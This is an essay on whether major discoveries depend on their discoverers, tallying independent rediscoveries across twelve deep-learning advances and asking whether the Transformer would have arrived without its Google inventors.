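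Another drug could also have treated some of the infections that penicillin did. Doctors made little use of Fleming's findings until a team at Oxford took them up about ten years later. At about the same time, René Dubos in New York deliberately searched soil bacteria for a substance that killed germs, and found one. It was too toxic to inject, but another search of soil microbes produced streptomycin in 1943. Without Fleming, effective antibiotics might have come only a few years later, though many people would have died because of the delay during a world war.

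In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani suggests that the discoveries with the greatest impact are more likely to be lucky ones, because established scientists tend to stay close to what they already know. He calls this a clue and not a proof, and his main example gives it little support. In the early 1900s the French chemist Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, because a dried film of collodion coated the inside. He put it in a cupboard and came back to it only when the growth of motoring created a need for shatterproof glass. By then other chemists also had a good reason to look for safer glass, so his accident may not have brought the invention forward by much.

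The photocopier is the only deliberate invention that Lemley accepts as having had no close rival. In 1938 Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, made a copy using static electricity to hold powder on a plate in the shape of the writing. Large companies were trying to improve photographic chemicals instead. The physicist Pál Selényi had published the experiments that inspired Carlson but did not see how to make an office copier from them.

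More than twenty companies heard Carlson's idea and turned him down, which is unusually good evidence that nobody else was about to build his machine. But by the early 1950s, 3M and Kodak were selling copiers that worked in other ways and needed special paper. The first really successful Xerox machine came out in 1959. Without Carlson, offices would still have had copiers, but they might have had to use worse ones for another decade or more.

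### Importance seen only afterwards

Carlson's difficulty in finding a backer fits Clancy's suggestion that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter's list includes such inventions, but its high overall rate of multiples can't show whether they were less likely than the others to have a parallel effort. If a fifth of the inventions had looked unimportant at the time, and 25% of those had a parallel effort, compared with 62.5% of the others, the total would still be the 55% that Potter found.

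Neglect also makes it easier for a discovery to become a multiple, because rivals are free to keep working on the problem. Neglected discoveries could therefore be made again as often as celebrated ones, even if the second discovery took decades longer. So the time until the second discovery would be a better test than the share of discoveries that were made again.

Another test could use Hill and Stein's data on proteins to compare each structure's predicted citations with those it later received. If Clancy is right, structures that turned out to be much more important than predicted should have had few teams competing to solve them.

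A discovery that looks unimportant may soon become important. GCHQ made little use of public-key encryption in the 1970s, but the growth of computer networks gave outside researchers a reason to look for it, and they soon found it. Likewise, there was little need for shatterproof glass until cars came along. Once a need appears, people start looking for a solution, so the absence of the original discoverer matters less.

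The wait could be much longer if the people who need a discovery have no reason to look in the right place. In the early 1960s Osamu Shimomura was studying why a certain jellyfish glows, and came across a green fluorescent protein. Thirty years later biologists began attaching it to other proteins to watch them inside living cells. They had wanted a good way to do this, but that would not have led them to study jellyfish. Without Shimomura, they might have used inferior dyes for many more years.

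### Signs that a discovery would be hard to replace

The most convincing sign that a discoverer was far ahead of others is that capable people heard about the discovery and rejected it or failed to understand it, as the companies that turned down Carlson did. A race between several teams suggests the opposite, even if only one finishes. Historians can find this kind of evidence in letters, rejected grant applications and the files of companies that said no, and it is better than the discoverer's own opinion.

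A discovery is also more likely to wait if it needs an unusual combination of knowledge. General relativity needed a physicist who was worried about gravity and had access to a kind of geometry that very few physicists knew. Einstein had to get it from Grossmann, an old classmate. Many people might have supplied either half, but hardly anyone was trying to put them together. When a discovery needs only a new instrument or a cheaper component, someone else can more easily make it.

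Losing a contributor causes a long delay, though, only if people would have taken up the discovery fairly soon and nothing else could have done the same job. These conditions are rarely met when the contributor has no rivals, because a discovery that nobody else was looking for is likely to be ignored. Some neural-network ideas also sat unused for years. The hardest contributor to replace may therefore be someone who has the idea and keeps pushing it until others accept it. Carlson spent six years looking for support before a research institute agreed to develop his process, and another inventor with the same idea might have given up.

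## Which deep-learning advances were made more than once?

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Several advances in the field are famous for having been made independently more than once, but estimating how common this is requires choosing a list of advances before checking which ones had rival inventors. The list used here has twelve well-known advances: backpropagation, convolutional networks, LSTM, deep image networks trained on graphics chips, variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks, residual connections, diffusion models, pretrained language models, contrastive image–text training, chain-of-thought prompting and flow matching.

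The four classes roughly follow Potter's: parallel success (a second working version that was apparently not a copy), parallel effort (a serious attempt), earlier description (only a written idea), and no known parallel.

### Backpropagation

Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Backpropagation does this for every weight with one run forwards and one calculation backwards. Changing one weight at a time would require a separate run for each, and NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights.

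Suppose unit j adds up the outputs y_i of the units below it, each multiplied by a weight w_ji, to get a total x_j, and its own output y_j is a smooth function of that total. If E is the error, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂E/∂x_j = ∂E/∂y_j × dy_j/dx_j

∂E/∂w_ji = ∂E/∂x_j × y_i

∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂E/∂x_j × w_ji

The second line gives the effect of each weight. The third gives the effect of each output in the layer below. The computer then repeats the process for that layer, starting from the first line. This takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network, however many weights it has.

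People in unrelated fields kept finding the reverse mode of differentiation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that Ostrowski used it for chemical engineering in about 1965. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose slopes took much more computation than the function itself.

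Paul Werbos, a Harvard student, found backpropagation in about 1971 while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. The essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews, reports that his thesis committee doubted the method would work and later said it was too simple for a Harvard PhD. Werbos asked the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for support, but Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so backpropagation can't train it. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to forecast nationalism, but did not publish the method properly until about 1982.

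That year the psychologist David Rumelhart also arrived at backpropagation, by extending a rule for training one layer of a network. He had not heard of Werbos, and later counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries of the method. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton argued that networks trained this way would get stuck in poor solutions, and spent more than a year on a rival method. Hinton later asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. Nobody accepted, so he programmed it himself in a weekend.

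Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation popular with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered variants, and LeCun had published his in 1985. Without Rumelhart, neural-network researchers would therefore still have had backpropagation by the mid-1980s, though they might have taken a few more years to adopt it.

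Backpropagation could have come much earlier. In the early 1960s Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single-layer networks by gradient descent, but failed to train two layers because they kept using units whose output jumps from 0 to 1. Widrow said they would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Control engineers already had a closely related method, and Widrow and Hoff lacked only a smoother unit.

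But an earlier discovery might not have changed much. Minsky said in 1991 that backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber estimates in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Slow, expensive computers explain why early versions had little effect better than why Widrow missed the idea, since deriving backpropagation takes only pen and paper.

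### Cheap chips and old ideas

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima built the basic design in Japan in 1979, but without backpropagation. Alex Waibel added backpropagation to a speech version in 1987. Wei Zhang in Japan added it to an image version in 1988, and LeCun's team at Bell Labs did the same in 1989. Zhang and LeCun's team succeeded in parallel, although both had Fukushima's design to build on.

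Long short-term memory (LSTM) is the only advance on the list with no known parallel. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and its learned gates control what a memory cell stores and releases. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described it in a 1995 report and a 1997 journal paper. Hochreiter had worked out in 1991 why ordinary recurrent networks forget. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published much the same diagnosis in 1994 but tried other remedies. The next widely used gated design appeared in 2014, but its designers already knew about LSTM, so its date doesn't show how long the field would have waited for one without LSTM.

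Both designs became far more useful when computing got cheaper. Graphics chips, developed mainly for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which is what neural networks need. Researchers ran a shallow network on one in 2004 and a convolutional network in 2006, and in 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made its chips much easier to program for other purposes. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory used graphics chips to set a record on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, although many researchers had believed that deep networks needed a separate stage of training first.

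Cireşan's convolutional network, DanNet, won a contest in Chinese handwriting recognition in May 2011. Sixteen months later AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto, won ImageNet, a much larger contest in recognising photographs. The Toronto team cited DanNet, but Krizhevsky had been working on convolutional networks since 2010, so he probably didn't get the idea from Cireşan. The two networks count as parallel successes, though there is some doubt about whether they were independent.

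Cireşan's and Hinton's groups both used methods that had been public for more than twenty years. Chips had become cheap enough for any laboratory to try these methods, and AlexNet took less than a week to train on two gaming cards. Losing one of the two groups would not have delayed the advance much. But most computer-vision researchers were using other methods, even though they could have bought the same cards. If both groups had been missing, the delay would have depended on how many others still believed in neural networks. Some did, including Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, which had trained other deep networks on graphics chips in 2009.

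### Disputes over credit

Schmidhuber argues that much celebrated work in deep learning repeats earlier work, often his own. He is not a neutral historian, but some of his dates help identify cases of repeated invention that a standard history would leave out.

Schmidhuber gives Linnainmaa priority for backpropagation, but acknowledges in his 2014 post *Who invented backpropagation?* that Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks. Hinton replied to Schmidhuber's criticisms in April 2020. Synced (2020), a technology news site, quotes Hinton as saying that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation were "completely wrong".

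The argument over generative adversarial networks, or GANs, is harder to settle. In June 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal trained one network to make fake images and another to tell them from real ones, so that each improved by competing with the other. Schmidhuber says this is a special case of a system he published in 1990, in which one network was rewarded for outputs whose consequences a second network failed to predict. In their paper, Goodfellow and his colleagues answered a comparison with a different Schmidhuber method, from the early 1990s, by pointing out that GANs were trained entirely through competition, whereas the older method used competition only to supplement another goal.

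Jürgen Schmidhuber claims that his 1990 system anticipated the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014. If he is right, Goodfellow's idea was less original. But nobody turned Schmidhuber's system into a good image generator for 24 years, so his claim doesn't suggest that GANs would have arrived in 2014 without Goodfellow. A February 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo is a closer match. It proposed training a network to fill in missing data against another that would judge the results. Niemitalo never built it, so his post counts only as an earlier description of GANs.

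A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps signals pass through very deep networks. Rosenblatt had drawn such connections in 1962, according to *backstory of backpropagation*, but had no good way to train the layers. In May 2015, Schmidhuber's group posted Highway Networks, which use gates to control how much of the input goes through. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft posted ResNet, which has no gates, that December. Schmidhuber calls ResNet a Highway Network with its gates open. The Microsoft team described the two as concurrent, and said Highway Networks had not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers. The team could have learned from the earlier paper in the seven months between the two, but may have started before it came out, so ResNet counts as a disputed case of parallel success.

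### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and to turn codes back into images. Once trained, it can make new images from random codes. For each image x, an encoder produces a range of possible codes z, with a mean μ and a spread σ, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the image from a code in that range. Training maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

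The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second measures how much the distribution of the encoder's codes, q(z|x), differs from a standard distribution, p(z). Keeping the two distributions close makes it likely that a random code from p(z) will produce a sensible image.

The difficulty is that the computer picks z at random, and backpropagation needs to know how z would respond to a change in μ or σ. The usual way around this gave very noisy estimates. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, instead wrote

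z = μ + σε

where ε is random noise whose distribution never changes. If σ rises by 0.1, z changes by 0.1ε, so backpropagation can pass straight through the calculation.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on the variational autoencoder on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind in London posted the same basic method 27 days later, on 16 January 2014. A later version of the Amsterdam paper acknowledges that the DeepMind team worked independently, and 27 days would have been very little time to derive the method again, run experiments and write them up. That summer, Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla published a closely related use of the reparameterization trick, which both earlier papers had used.

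Without Kingma and Welling, the field would therefore have been delayed by a month at most. All three groups wanted to fit probability models to large datasets with the methods that were working well for neural networks, and software had begun to compute gradients automatically. But Hinton and others had paired an encoder with a decoder in a similar way in 1995, and nobody seems to have combined these ideas in the eighteen years between.

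### From diffusion models to flow matching

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues posted the idea in March 2015. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a similar method in July 2019 through an older statistical technique called score matching, and in June 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues showed that the two led to almost the same training procedure. Song and Ermon took a different route, but they could have read the 2015 paper, so it is uncertain whether their work was independent. The gap of more than four years shows how slowly a good idea can spread when a rival method makes better pictures, as GANs did then.

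Flow matching took only a month to appear three times. Like a diffusion model, it turns noise into data, but it learns a velocity that tells each point which way to move. In the simplest version, the computer takes a random noise sample x₀ and a real image x₁, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

Here t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the image. The velocity along this line is x₁ − x₀, so training adjusts the network's velocity v to minimise the average of

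‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Many of these lines cross, and where they do, the network learns their average direction. To make an image, the computer starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocities.

Xingchao Liu and colleagues in Texas posted this method as rectified flow on 7 September 2022. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden in New York posted a version on 30 September that also allowed curved paths. Yaron Lipman and colleagues, mostly at Meta, posted *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) on 6 October. They started from the gradually changing distributions used in diffusion models and obtained the straight-line method as one case. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) credits all three papers.

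All three teams submitted to the ICLR conference, whose deadline was 28 September. The second and third teams therefore had three weeks between Liu's preprint and their own submissions, which makes copying very unlikely. The shared deadline may also make the work look more simultaneous than it was, because a team that was ready in July and a team that wanted until November would both have submitted in September.

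All three had the same recent work to build on. Earlier flow models were slow to train because the computer had to simulate the whole path at every step. By 2021 diffusion researchers had shown that a network could learn from random points along the path, and that their models could run as flows without added randomness. Training a flow the same way was an obvious next step, at least to people who knew both subjects. Stefano Peluchetti had put a closely related method online in 2021, but it attracted much less attention.

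### Language, pictures and prompts

A pretrained language model learns from a large amount of ordinary text before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google tried this in 2015. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder posted ULMFiT, which worked well on several tasks, and four weeks later a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington posted ELMo. ELMo extended that team's own 2017 work, so it was not a quick response to ULMFiT. The two models used pretraining differently, but either would have shown other researchers that pretraining was worth pursuing.

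Contrastive image–text training teaches a model to pick the right caption for a picture from many wrong ones. OpenAI announced CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, on 5 January 2021. Google posted ALIGN, trained on 1.8 billion pairs, 37 days later. Google could hardly have planned and finished ALIGN in that time. But in October 2020 a Stanford team had posted ConVIRT, which used the same method on medical images, and OpenAI described CLIP as a simplified version of it. CLIP and ALIGN therefore suggest that the advance did not depend on either company alone, but they are weaker evidence about whether it depended on the Stanford team.

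Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named and tested it in January 2022. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had shown in February 2021 how prompts could make a model solve a problem in steps, but they tried only a few examples, so their work counts as a parallel effort. Another team that included Google researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps in November 2021, but this is weaker evidence because the two teams may have shared ideas. Wei's team found that the method helped only very large models, so hardly anyone could have shown its value before about 2020.

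### The count

| Advance | Earliest version and closest parallel | Class | Gap | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Ostrowski, about 1965; Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, about 1971 | Parallel success | About 5 years, then 1 | Strong |
| Convolutional networks trained on images | Zhang, 1988; LeCun, 1989 | Parallel success | About 1 year | Fair; shared Fukushima's design |
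| LSTM | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995 | No known parallel | None recorded | Not applicable |
| Deep image networks on graphics chips | DanNet, May 2011; AlexNet, September 2012 | Parallel success | 16 months | Partial |
| Variational autoencoders | Amsterdam, December 2013; DeepMind, January 2014 | Parallel success | 27 days | Strong |
| GANs | Niemitalo, February 2010; Goodfellow, June 2014 | Earlier description | 4 years (24 on Schmidhuber's account) | Fair |
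| Residual connections | Highway Networks, May 2015; ResNet, December 2015 | Parallel success | 7 months | Disputed |
| Diffusion models | Sohl-Dickstein, March 2015; Song and Ermon, July 2019 | Parallel success | 4 years 4 months | Partial |
| Pretrained language models | ULMFiT, January 2018; ELMo, February 2018 | Parallel success | 4 weeks | Strong; shared earlier work |
| Contrastive image–text training | CLIP, January 2021; ALIGN, February 2021 | Parallel success | 37 days | Strong; shared earlier work |
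| Chain-of-thought prompting | Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021; Wei, January 2022 | Parallel effort | 11 months | Uncertain |
| Flow matching | Texas, 7 September 2022; New York, 30 September; Meta, 6 October | Parallel success | 23 days, then 6 | Strong |

Nine of the twelve advances (75%) had a parallel success, about twice the 38% that Potter found among famous inventions. Also counting parallel efforts and descriptions raises the total to eleven (92%), compared with Potter's 55%. Excluding the three parallel successes whose independence is partial or disputed leaves six (50%). With only twelve cases, the 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from 21% to 79%, which includes Potter's 38%, so the stricter figure is not good evidence that deep learning differs from older technologies.

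Variational autoencoders, pretrained language models, contrastive training and flow matching each had a second working version within about five weeks. That is a third of the list, whereas Hill and Stein's protein data suggested roughly a 10% chance that a rival would finish promising work within months of the winner. If the other rivals stopped after five weeks because they had heard about the first version, the earlier formula gives an average delay of about three months without the winner. But the formula treats all twelve advances as alike, and the long waits around diffusion models and LSTM suggest that they differed.

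There are other reasons to expect a high count of multiples. All twelve advances are famous, so people have searched their histories thoroughly. Flow matching is less famous than the rest, and may have made the list partly because it is well known as a multiple. Fast preprints lower the count by forestalling slower rivals, but they also make the recorded gaps between inventions too short.

The teams also read the same papers and used the same software, and their members often trained in the same laboratories. Between them, Hinton's and Schmidhuber's groups produced LSTM, Highway Networks, both early image networks on graphics chips, and at least one version of backpropagation. Merton similarly observed that the same great names recur across many discoveries made more than once. Each advance might still have been made if one of the two men had been absent, but losing either of them early could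 have delayed several advances, and losing both would have removed each man's substitute.

All four near-ties date from 2013 or later, when far more people were working on neural networks. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that submissions to ICLR grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. The record since 2013 is therefore a better guide than the history of LSTM to problems that many researchers are working on today, though a researcher with an unpopular idea may still be the only one pursuing it.

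### Duplication in ordinary papers

Famous advances are weak evidence of how often ordinary machine-learning papers repeat one another, and nobody has measured this well. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found few simultaneous inventions at ICLR, but its citation check can miss real ones. Flow matching and rectified flow, both presented at ICLR in 2023, are one of the clearest cases in the field, yet the check would reject them because *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* cites the rectified-flow paper. The only pair on the same topic that the study confirmed was a paper on how robots judge whether objects fit together and a benchmark for safe robot hands, which don't seem to describe the same discovery.

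Two studies from 2026 measured how much papers resemble earlier ones. One of them, *More of the same?*, compared papers in eight fields, including machine learning, with papers from the previous five years. On average across the fields, the share of text that closely matched an earlier passage rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The share roughly tripled, but from a very low level, and researchers who use the same AI writing tools could produce similar sentences about different ideas.

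*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by an AI model with human papers about automated research. The human papers were many times more likely to repeat an approach or research plan from earlier work. Some of this repetition came from groups continuing their own projects, so resemblance to older papers can't be used to count independent discoveries.

ICLR's submission records could provide a better count of repeated inventions. Teams submit to the same deadline before the conference makes the submissions public, so two teams that submitted the same method, with no preprint available beforehand, could not have copied it from each other's papers. The count would have to include rejected papers, because 71% of them never appeared elsewhere, and some may have described a method that another team published first.

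## Would attention and the Transformer have arrived without their inventors?

The list of twelve advances left out the two behind most large language models. Attention lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter for each step of its output, and at least two groups developed forms of it in 2014. The Transformer, a network design built on attention, has no known second inventor. Eight researchers at Google published it in June 2017. Without them, the field might have waited months or years for something as good, and experts disagree about which.

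### What attention computes

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. From that list, an attention layer calculates three more: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to work out how relevant each word is, then blends the words' values in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the calculation for a whole text as

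Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each row of Q, K and V belongs to one word, and d_k is how many numbers a key contains. QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of words. To get a score, the computer multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

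If keys had only four numbers, the query for "bank" in "river bank flooded" might be (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

If one number in each value indicated water, and it was 1 for "river", 0 for "bank" and 1 for "flooded", the blend for "bank" would be 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76. The next layer would receive a version of "bank" shifted towards its river meaning and away from its money meaning. These numbers are invented, and the numbers in a trained network rarely have such clear meanings.

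Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one word, leaving almost no slope for training to follow. The first Transformer ran eight of these calculations side by side in each layer so that each could pick up different relationships between words. It also added a signal for each word's position, because attention alone doesn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

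### Why dropping recurrence made training faster

In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, the state after word t is

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the new word and h_{t−1} is the state after the previous one. The computer can't start on the second word until it has finished the first, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row. That leaves much of a graphics chip idle. Processing several texts together helps, but memory limits how many long texts fit.

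In an attention layer, no word's result depends on another word's result from the same layer, so a computer can calculate them all at once. The layers still have to run in order, but the first Transformer had six in each half, however long the text was. Information can also pass between any two words in one step, whereas a recurrent network has to carry it through every word in between.

Attention also needs less arithmetic than recurrence on short texts. For n words with d numbers each, an attention layer needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With 512 numbers per word, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 words, but about twenty times as many for 10,000. Its advantage on very long texts therefore comes from processing words in parallel.

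During training, a Transformer already has the correct translation, so it can predict every word at the same time, as long as the later words are hidden from each prediction. Once trained, it still writes a translation one word at a time.

### From translation to the Transformer

Neural translation programs in 2014 typically encoded each sentence as a single fixed-length list of numbers and produced the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that such a list couldn't hold all the information in a long sentence. Their program kept a separate list for each word and took a new weighted average of those lists before writing each word of the translation. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training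 raised it to 28.5. An older system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3, but the new one did slightly better on sentences without rare words.

Bahdanau and colleagues posted their translation paper in September 2014. Seven weeks later, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described a network that used attention to read from and write to an external memory, and that learned to copy and sort lists. Alex Graves had already used a similar weighting in 2013, in a network that generated handwriting, so he didn't need the translation paper to arrive at the idea. Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook also described memory networks in October 2014. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) describes these as an early attempt to separate a network's memory from its computation. The first version picked out individual memories instead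 of blending them, so it resembles Bahdanau's attention less closely.

Attention therefore counts as a parallel success, with a gap of weeks or about a year depending on whether the handwriting network qualifies. Jürgen Schmidhuber also has a claim to the idea, because in the early 1990s he described networks that set another network's weights as they read, and researchers later showed that one version was equivalent to a simplified form of attention. Nobody built a good translator from it in the following twenty years, so it is weak evidence about timing.

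The 2014 translation program used attention only between the original text and its translation. In January 2016, in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, Cheng, Dong and Lapata applied attention within a single text, so that the program could use all the earlier words when processing each new one. They put it inside an LSTM because they wanted a program that read from left to right as people do. Adding attention cut a one-layer LSTM's perplexity from 115 to 108. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

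Five months later a team at Google removed the LSTM. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) built a model to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their simplest version matched words between the two sentences and ignored word order. It got 86.3% right, the same as the model by Cheng and colleagues, with about a ninth as many parameters. Adding attention within each sentence raised accuracy to 86.8%. They pointed out that the computer could process all the words in parallel.

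This was most of the idea behind the Transformer, but the program could only sort pairs of sentences into three classes. It also took very little account of word order. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it, both versions accepted the statement that horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog.

Other teams were trying to replace recurrence with convolutions, a technique used on images that they applied along a text instead. DeepMind's ByteNet and Google's Extended Neural GPU appeared in late 2016, and Facebook's ConvS2S followed in May 2017. All three could process every position at once, but information took several layers to travel between distant words. ConvS2S also used attention between the original text and its translation.

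| Date | Design | Attention | Recurrent? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues | Between two texts | Yes | Translation |
| January 2016 | Cheng and colleagues | Within one text | Yes | Predicting and classifying text |
| June 2016 | Parikh and colleagues | Between and within | No | Classifying pairs of sentences |
| October 2016 | ByteNet | None | No | Translation |
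| May 2017 | ConvS2S | Between two texts | No | Translation |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Between and within | No | Translation |

Gundersen writes in *A History of Large Language Models* (2025) that the Transformer's designers built a network that was in some sense all attention, though they did not invent attention itself. Vaswani and colleagues believed theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another using attention within each text, without recurrence or convolution. Nobody seems to have found an earlier or simultaneous example of this combination, even though each separate feature had a precedent or a rival by May 2017.

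"Attention Is All You Need" presented two main Transformer models. The smaller one scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 25.2 for ConvS2S, and took about a third as much compute to train. On English-to-French, it scored lower than ConvS2S, 38.1 against 40.5. The larger model scored higher than ConvS2S on both, with 28.4 and 41.8. ConvS2S, the nearest rival, was clearly worse overall, but it was a working translation system and had come out only five weeks earlier.

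The closest precedent, the 2016 sentence classifier, was not independent of the Transformer. Jakob Uszkoreit was one of the four people who developed the classifier, and he also proposed replacing recurrence with attention in the Transformer. Without him, the field might have had neither. The Transformer paper's note on contributions credits Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first models, and Noam Shazeer with the scaling by √d_k, running several attention calculations in parallel, and the position signal. It is hard to say which of them the project could have done without.

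The lack of a known parallel to the Transformer is also only weak evidence that nobody else was close to inventing it. The paper went online as soon as it was ready, and the design took only twelve hours to train on eight graphics chips, so a rival team could have switched to it within days. Any such team would have left only a forestalled multiple, an independent discovery cut short because someone else published first.

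### The argument between Gwern and Christiano

In 2021 the independent writer Gwern Branwen and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about this online while discussing whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps. Christiano accepted that a jump could happen if researchers had huge amounts of compute that their existing methods couldn't use and then found a method that could. But he didn't think the Transformer was a good example.

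Gwern thought the Transformer was a very good design. In Gwern's view, recurrent networks couldn't make good use of much more compute, and it would have taken more than a tweak or two to get from them to a design that could. Without Transformers, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent network, been disappointed by it, and stopped. Other companies would have had no success to copy, and researchers would have kept training recurrent networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. Gwern thought history showed this, because no recurrent network that scaled as well had appeared.

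Christiano replied that what would have happened depends on what other people would have tried instead, which nobody can observe. He also asked which alternative history Gwern had in mind. By 2017 attention was already popular as an addition to LSTMs. Gwern might have been imagining a world where attention never caught on, or one where everybody used it for translation but nobody thought of applying it within a text. Christiano said he might agree with Gwern about the consequences of such a scenario but find it too implausible to be interesting. He still thought Transformers were a big deal, and offered to bet Gwern about either history or the future.

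Christiano is right that the absence of better recurrent networks by 2021 doesn't show they were impossible. Once the Transformer worked, most people who might have improved recurrent networks had a good reason to stop. We would expect to see Gwern's evidence whether the Transformer was irreplaceable or had merely arrived first. Another participant recalled that Gwern had earlier seemed to expect recurrent and convolutional networks, with minor changes, to do about as well as Transformers at large scale.

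Teams at Google, DeepMind and Facebook had each set out to remove recurrence and had partly succeeded, which is better evidence for Christiano than the popularity of attention. That popularity isn't conclusive, because it shows only that the parts were available, as those of variational autoencoders were for eighteen years before anyone combined them.

### Could someone have worked it out?

Gwern later made a case that sounds more like Christiano's. *You Could've Invented Transformers* (2025) proposed a tutorial that would reach the design one reasonable step at a time. It would start with a table of how often words follow each other. The table is no help with word combinations that weren't in its data, so the next step is to give similar words similar lists of numbers and train a network on them. That network looks at only a few words at a time, so the reader would slide it along the text,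 which makes it a convolution. Distant words still barely affect each other, so the reader would let every position mix with every other, first in fixed proportions and then in proportions that depend on the words themselves. The result is close to attention, and adding position signals and a few refinements gives a Transformer.

Gwern calls the move to queries, keys and values the trickiest step and admits it isn't obvious. Gwern also presents the proposal as an imaginary history for teaching, and says the real design came from a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the proposal's steps came after the Transformer. Dynamic convolutions, networks whose mixing proportions depend on the words, date from 2019, and MLP-Mixer, the best-known network that mixes all positions in fixed proportions, dates from 2021. In the argument with Christiano, Gwern had said that designs like MLP-Mixer came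 from people asking how much of a Transformer they could remove. So nobody in 2017 could have followed this route as written. It shows that the Transformer makes sense in hindsight, as most good inventions do.

Later recurrent networks are better evidence that something else could have done the job. Suppose a network updates its state by the rule

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t

where a_t and b_t depend only on the current word. Substituting the same rule for h_{t−1} gives

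h_t = a_t a_{t−1} h_{t−2} + (a_t b_{t−1} + b_t)

which has the same form but covers two words. The computer can merge all neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results, and get through 1,000 words in about ten rounds. An LSTM doesn't allow this, because its gates depend on the previous state.

Eric Martin and Chris Cundy applied this trick to recurrent networks in September 2017, three months after the Transformer came out. In November 2016, James Bradbury and colleagues at Salesforce had already posted a network that used convolutions for most of its computation and kept only a very simple recurrent step. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, a state-space model from December 2023, uses a recurrence of this kind whose coefficients depend on the input. A version with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size at predicting text.

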